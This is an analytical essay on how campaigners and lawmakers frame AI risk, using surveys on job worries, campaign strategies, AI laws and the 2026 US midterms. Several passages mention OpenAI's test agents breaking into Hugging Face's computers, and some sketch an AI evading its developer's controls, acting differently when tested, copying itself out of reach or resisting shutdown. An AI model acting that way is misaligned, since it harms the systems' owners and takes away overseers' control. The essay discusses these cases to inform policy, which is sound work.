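*Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, an analysis in a student journal, covers 1,074 of the respondents. Among those who rated their comfort at 0 to 2, 77.4% were worried about jobs, compared with 58.5% of those who rated it at 6 or more. After adjustment for age, education, attitudes to technology and other differences, each extra point of comfort was associated with 8% lower odds of worry.

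For example, a person with no comfort at all might have a 75% chance of being worried, which is odds of 3 to 1. Ten more points of comfort would multiply the odds by 0.92 ten times, leaving about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval puts that chance anywhere from 37% to 73%.

The survey also asked how comfortable people were with an operation by a medical robot. The link between this comfort and worry about jobs was slightly weaker than the link for cars and not statistically significant, but the two results are too close to show a real difference between cars and robots.

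The correlation is equally consistent with three explanations: unease about driverless cars spreads to AI as a whole, as supporters of device examples might argue; unease about AI spreads to cars; or some people are wary of most new technology. The question about jobs also doesn't measure whether people uncomfortable with driverless cars worry more about losing control of advanced AI.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey that covered both smart speakers and views of AI's impact, so researchers could make a similar comparison for voice assistants, between people who own a smart speaker and people who don't. A difference would be hard to interpret, because people who dislike AI may avoid buying a speaker.

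Familiarity with AI in general does not appear to reassure people. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. In the late 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of understanding, and worry can lead people to read more. But the results make it less likely that people will see advanced AI as harmless once they are used to chatbots.

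### The truck driver's example

In the General Social Survey, people who were less comfortable with driverless cars worried more about jobs. Self-driving vehicles can also raise this worry for a reason unrelated to comfort or safety. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who pictured self-driving trucks taking his job, has more to fear if the trucks drive well, since a company would still need a driver for an unreliable truck.

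His worry therefore grows as the machines become more capable, just as worry about loss of control does, but the trucks always obey their owners. A campaigner who used them to introduce advanced AI might convey that capable machines can do harm, but leave the listener thinking about wages rather than loss of control.

Theusch is also less typical than he may seem. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. An office worker who hears about self-driving trucks may think about other people's jobs, or about sharing a motorway with the trucks.

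Later in the interview, Theusch brought up killer robots by citing *The Terminator*, which he said "people relate to". He, at least, used the trucks to illustrate unemployment but turned to a film to illustrate the end of humanity.

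## What the evidence means for campaigns and laws

Campaign groups already use three strategies to win support for laws on advanced AI, but no experiment has compared them, so the evidence for each is indirect. Take Ron Theusch, the truck driver who fears for his job. A campaigner could talk to him about self-driving trucks and hope that his worry makes him support rules for all AI. She could use the same trucks to get him thinking about who owns them and who gains when drivers lose their work. Or she could leave out the trucks and tell him that advanced AI might kill everyone.

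### Using everyday harms to build demand

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose paper came partly from the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, recommend starting with jobs and children. They reason that officials and lobbyists largely decide what happens to AI as long as the public gives it low priority. Stories about everyday harms raise its priority, and parents, workers and other groups then put pressure on politicians at the same time. They call this pressure "policy demand" and hope it will produce laws broad enough to cover dangers that few voters had in mind. They compare the process with environmental policy, in which air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to form a single political cause.

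The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the last one. Messages about jobs and children did well in the paper's message test, and searches for "AI regulation" rose after news of a teenager's suicide. But people in the focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme people found most compelling may not be the one that produces the most demand for laws.

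Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the step from everyday harms to laws on catastrophic risk is "not automatic". A campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots, or provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic. They propose that campaigners present each harm as a sign of a wider problem.

One of their findings looks like evidence that people already make this connection, but the people quoted felt that they were losing control to the owners of the machines, not to the machines. The finding is that a group of educated, politically active people who use AI a lot and worry about their jobs placed AI within "a wider narrative of loss of control". One complained about exploited labour and another about rich people who "just see dollar signs". This feeling of losing control to the owners could increase support for regulating AI companies, but FrameWorks also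 wants campaigners to appeal to it for a different purpose.

### Moving people from fear to accountability

The FrameWorks Institute argues in its August 2026 toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, that two unhelpful stories dominate public discussion. One presents AI as unstoppable progress, and the other presents it as an independent force that threatens humanity. The toolkit recommends replacing both with an account of the people who design and use AI, the institutions they work for, and the injustices that AI can repeat.

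Trippenbach and colleagues want to use a story about lost jobs to help bring about laws that also cover catastrophe. FrameWorks would use the same story to shift people's attention from catastrophe to power and fairness.

The toolkit's advice rules out most device examples. It tells campaigners to connect AI to systems such as health care and policing, and not to treat it as "a stand-alone gadget or app". It says a good example should show what decision is being made, what data it uses, how inequality shapes the data, and who suffers and why. Software that helps a landlord choose tenants meets these criteria well. The Tempe crash doesn't, because the car's failure to recognise a woman with a bicycle had no obvious connection with inequality.

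Earlier tests by FrameWorks, which had no comparison group, suggest that this strategy can change the subject of a conversation. The toolkit's definition of AI is a larger problem for someone who worries about loss of control. The toolkit again describes AI as a process that finds patterns in data, partly because this "counters myths about consciousness or autonomy". But autonomy doesn't require consciousness, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without a person directing each step.

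A campaigner could not easily explain that breach while following the toolkit's advice to avoid describing AI as having "its own intentions, motivations, or agency". She could truthfully say that OpenAI chose to build the agents and was responsible for containing them, which supports holding developers to account. But if she left out what the agents did by themselves, her listeners would not learn why developers need to test how a system behaves as well as how people use it.

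The toolkit's emphasis on human responsibility would still be useful in a campaign about advanced AI. Telling people that identifiable companies decide what to build gives them a reason to support a law, and it doesn't require promising that anyone will always be able to control the result.

### Stating the danger directly

ControlAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, tell people plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The best argument for this approach is probably that both groups want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. A worried parent has a reason to support age limits on chatbots, but she has no reason to support an international halt to the development of more powerful AI unless someone has explained why it might be dangerous.

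Being direct also avoids a risk in the Seismic Foundation's strategy. Voters may feel deceived if they learn that a campaign about children's chatbots mainly aimed to prevent extinction, and companies that oppose regulation would have reason to tell them.

Direct warnings seem to work better when the speaker has more time. Short messages about existential risk came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but many people raised their estimates of the danger after an hour's discussion at Harvard with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Direct warnings may therefore suit meetings with lawmakers better than advertisements, and ControlAI puts much of its effort into briefing lawmakers.

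Events in September 2026 suggest that lawmakers respond to direct warnings. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) reported that many politicians wanted immediate action after disturbing news from Anthropic. A *Politico* report, quoted in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026), described a "surge in AI panic on Capitol Hill" as industry leaders warned of existential threats. But it also said that consultants were privately telling Democrats in close races to avoid discussing AI regulation. The consultants feared that technology groups would spend heavily against anyone who raised it.

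These warnings came from people inside the AI industry, who may be more convincing than a campaign group. Lawmakers' alarm also doesn't show that voters would have reacted the same way.

### Different examples suggest different laws

The weak link in the Seismic Foundation's strategy is easier to see in the remedies that each example brings to mind.

| Example | Remedies it suggests | Limitation for advanced AI |
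|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car crashes | Crash reports, recalls, liability | They mostly work after the harm, while people still control the system |
| A chatbot harms a teenager | Age limits, parental controls, consumer-protection lawsuits | They don't cover agents that no child uses |
| AI replaces workers | Retraining, benefits, a tax on robots | They don't affect how the AI behaves |
| Hiring software discriminates | Bias audits, limits on using AI in hiring | They cover certain uses, not the most capable systems as such |
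| AI agents break into another company | Testing before release, incident reports by developers, limits on training | Tests may miss the problem, and limits are hard to enforce across borders |

In one week of October 2026, US officials responded differently to two kinds of AI risk. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modelling their case on a consumer-protection suit against Meta. Meanwhile, a federal group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on risks that included "model control" and asked an official to set up incident reporting. The lawsuit could succeed without making it easier to detect an AI agent that evades its developer's controls.

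US vehicle law shows why a crash is a poor guide to rules for advanced AI. Manufacturers certify their own cars and can sell them without federal approval. They must report certain crashes that involve automated driving and recall cars with safety defects. This system worked for Cruise, but a recall would be useless for an AI system that had copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach.

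The lesson people draw from a crash also depends on where they live. In the European Union, authorities must approve a type of car before manufacturers can sell it. A German who hears about the Tempe crash might therefore ask who approved the car, which is closer to the question campaigners want people to ask about advanced AI.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, was written for the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law covers loss of control more directly than vehicle rules do, but it has gaps. Its definition of an incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury, so an agent that only damaged computer systems might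 not qualify on that ground. The law also doesn't require developers to get state approval for a model, and it doesn't limit how much computing power they use to train one.

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of danger, with separate duties for each. One set covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Another covers general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk uses will begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment in force since July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

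A European campaign about biased hiring could therefore strengthen the duties for high-risk uses without changing those for developers of powerful models. A campaign about car crashes might affect neither, because the Act leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle laws.

### Remedies that could cover both

Trippenbach and colleagues reply that some remedies work for both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. Their main example is suicides linked to chatbots, which they say could prompt mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules, and transparency with whistleblower protection.

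Testing is the most promising of the four, but different risks require very different tests. A tester can find out whether a chatbot encourages suicide by sending it messages like those of a distressed teenager and reading the replies. Investigating loss of control would require finding out whether a system can get around its restrictions and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A law passed after a teenager's death might require only the first kind of test. But it could also create a regulator with trained staff and the power to demand access to models, and adding a test to that regulator's list would be easier than creating a new regulator.

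Liability carries over less well to advanced AI, because no company can pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on eliminating the risk. Nobody could enforce liability at all after a disaster that killed everyone.

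Whistleblower protection is probably the policy that carries over best from everyday technology to advanced AI. An engineer who knows that her company is hiding something needs the same protection whether the secret concerns harm to children or an AI system that evades monitoring.

### Whether worry about jobs becomes political demand

The best experimental evidence on public demand for policy concerns jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues registered their plans and then surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned some people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. These people had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. A control group of 3,304 read no statement.

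In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, after adjusting for differences such as age and occupation.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: worse conditions and fewer jobs | +6.7 points | No significant change |
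| Balanced: an uncertain future with gains and losses | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic: higher productivity and new jobs | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want action from politicians, but not more likely to act themselves. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced "mobilization potential", although the paper's subtitle says this of politicising AI in general. Across all groups, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The link to the petition website came at the end of the survey, so some of those who didn't sign may have just wanted to finish.

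It is less clear whether the statements affected support for particular laws. In their results section, Battiston and colleagues report that all three, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, although not all of these increases were statistically significant. But in the discussion, they write that messages about the harm AI does to workers don't increase support for policies that protect them. Both could be true if any mention of the subject, gloomy or cheerful, makes people a little keener on policies of all kinds.

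About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. A US presidential election and the fall of the German government had happened in the meantime, and one short statement should not be expected to have an effect that lasts through such events. A campaign can repeat its message, but the result suggests that an immediate change in survey answers may not reflect lasting public demand for a policy.

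The experiment's list of nine policies is a bigger limitation on what it can show about laws on advanced AI. The list included a tax on robots, a minimum wage, the break-up of large technology companies and "stronger regulations on AI and social media", but nothing about testing powerful models or limiting their training. Even a large effect on support for regulation would not have shown that worry about jobs affects support for laws on advanced AI.

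### What officials and voters want

Public demand for policy also has to reach lawmakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

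ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have made officials keener on regulation by letting them see and use a capable product. That would be encouraging for campaigners who use familiar examples. But officials were also exposed to a year of warnings about AI, including calls to pause its development, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two.

Their support for specific policies looks more like a response to present harms. Among them, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers, and 72% supported regulation to ensure that *deployed* AI systems are safe, robust and fair. That last policy could cover some advanced AI, but it would not obviously cover systems that a company is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

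Fifty-two percent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which may make them more open to a direct explanation of the risks. But Hatz and colleagues surveyed only local officials, most of whom didn't expect to make such decisions in the next few years. Members of Congress, who might vote on a national law, could have very different views.

A survey of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts supports campaigning on several kinds of risk at once. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked both groups to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, from privacy violations to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. The researchers conclude that governments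 might best address people's concerns by balancing their efforts across all classes of risk.

That is a reasonable suggestion, but the ratings don't establish it. A government also needs to know what each remedy costs and how well it works. It might do better to spend more on an unlikely disaster that it can prevent cheaply than on a likely harm that no law would reduce. Respondents were asked how fast AI should develop and who should manage its risks, but not to choose between remedies. More than half of each group preferred international bodies, treaties and non-governmental organisations, a preference that neither a vehicle recall nor a state law would satisfy.

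Voters who thought an AI-driven financial meltdown was likely tended to think catastrophic risks were likely too, while experts judged the two more independently. Concern about one danger could lead to concern about another, or some people may simply be more pessimistic in general, which would fit the survey that linked worry about AI with worry about drunk drivers.

### The 2026 midterm elections

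The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the largest real-world test so far of campaigning on AI's everyday harms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

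Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which campaigns paid for messages about holding technology companies to account. The most common linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption. This is partly a product of how Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, looked for them. Its search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but nothing about extinction or loss of control, so the count can't show how rare such warnings were. There was at least one. An advertisement in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

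Campaigns usually test messages before spending money on them, so the advertisements are evidence that strategists expected these themes to win votes. It is much less certain that the themes did win votes. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. Yet *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results can be right, because a voter who puts the economy first may also agree, when a pollster mentions it, that AI was a major factor. Her concern may be her electricity bill.

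Groups that favour AI safety did well, and groups funded by the AI industry did badly. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) But many of those Republicans would have lost anyway in a Democratic landslide. Win rates also depend on which races a group enters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, points out that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed some candidates who were always going to win, and that all of those candidates won.

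Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted directly on one consequence of AI. According to Gage, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside such measures and certain local races. He also reports Goldman Sachs's warning that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45% of planned growth in US capacity.

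Opposition to data centres may be the clearest case of an everyday harm leading to a measure that affects advanced AI, though perhaps not in the way Trippenbach and colleagues intended. People who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills may also slow the training of more powerful models, which needs enormous computing power. They can do this without worrying about loss of control or even having heard of it. But a company could build elsewhere, and fewer data centres wouldn't make any particular model safer.

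WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how companies test their models before release. Hashim predicts a law requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, which would go further than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill by one Democrat and one Republican. President Trump would still have to sign the law Hashim predicts. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI. She has an obvious interest in interpreting the result that way.

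There is also reason to doubt that Congress will prioritize testing. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats need AI policies that change how voters feel in their daily lives. Lower electricity bills would do that, and safer chatbots for children might, but most people will never notice a law on testing if it works.

If a strong law passes, the September warnings from AI companies' leaders or the earlier Hugging Face breach could explain it, so its passage wouldn't prove that campaigning on everyday harms worked. Researchers could learn more by comparing Democrats from similar districts. If those who had campaigned on jobs or electricity bills were also more likely to support testing of advanced AI, that would be some evidence that demand for policy on everyday harms carries over to advanced AI, although they might already have been more in favor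 of regulating AI.

### Rewriting a message about a car

A campaigner who wants to keep a device example can at least say where the comparison stops. Here is an invented message of the usual kind:

> In 2018, a self-driving car failed to recognise a woman crossing a road in Arizona and killed her. Companies are now building far more powerful AI. If we can't trust AI to drive, how can we trust it with our future?

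The last sentence invites readers to conclude that AI will be safe once it drives well. The following version is a suggestion that nobody has tested:

In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona failed to recognise a woman crossing a road and killed her. Better software might have saved her. Advanced AI could be dangerous even when it works well, because a very capable system could have a goal that nobody wanted and stop people from switching it off. It wouldn't have to be broken or conscious to do this. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, which took skill. Although we can recall a faulty car after a crash, we may not be able to recall an AI that resists us, so companies should have to test their AI systems for this danger before releasing them.

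The rewrite contradicts the false beliefs that only a defective system could be dangerous and that AI would need to be conscious to act against people. It uses the breach to show that skill can cause harm, without claiming that the agents resisted being switched off. It also explains why the remedy for cars isn't enough. A campaigner who thinks companies should stop building such systems altogether would need a different last sentence.

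The new version could still fail. It is more than twice as long, and readers may remember the dead woman and forget the explanation. Its first two sentences also describe an example that it then sets aside, so a campaigner might do better to start with the breach.

An experiment could compare four versions of the warning, all of equal length: one with no example, one with the crash, one with the crash and its limits as an example, and one with only the breach. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two would take roughly 6,300 people in all. Researchers should ask people what worries them most, how they understand the danger, and whether they would prefer recalls or testing before release. They should ask again two months later, since the effects of the statements about jobs had disappeared by then.
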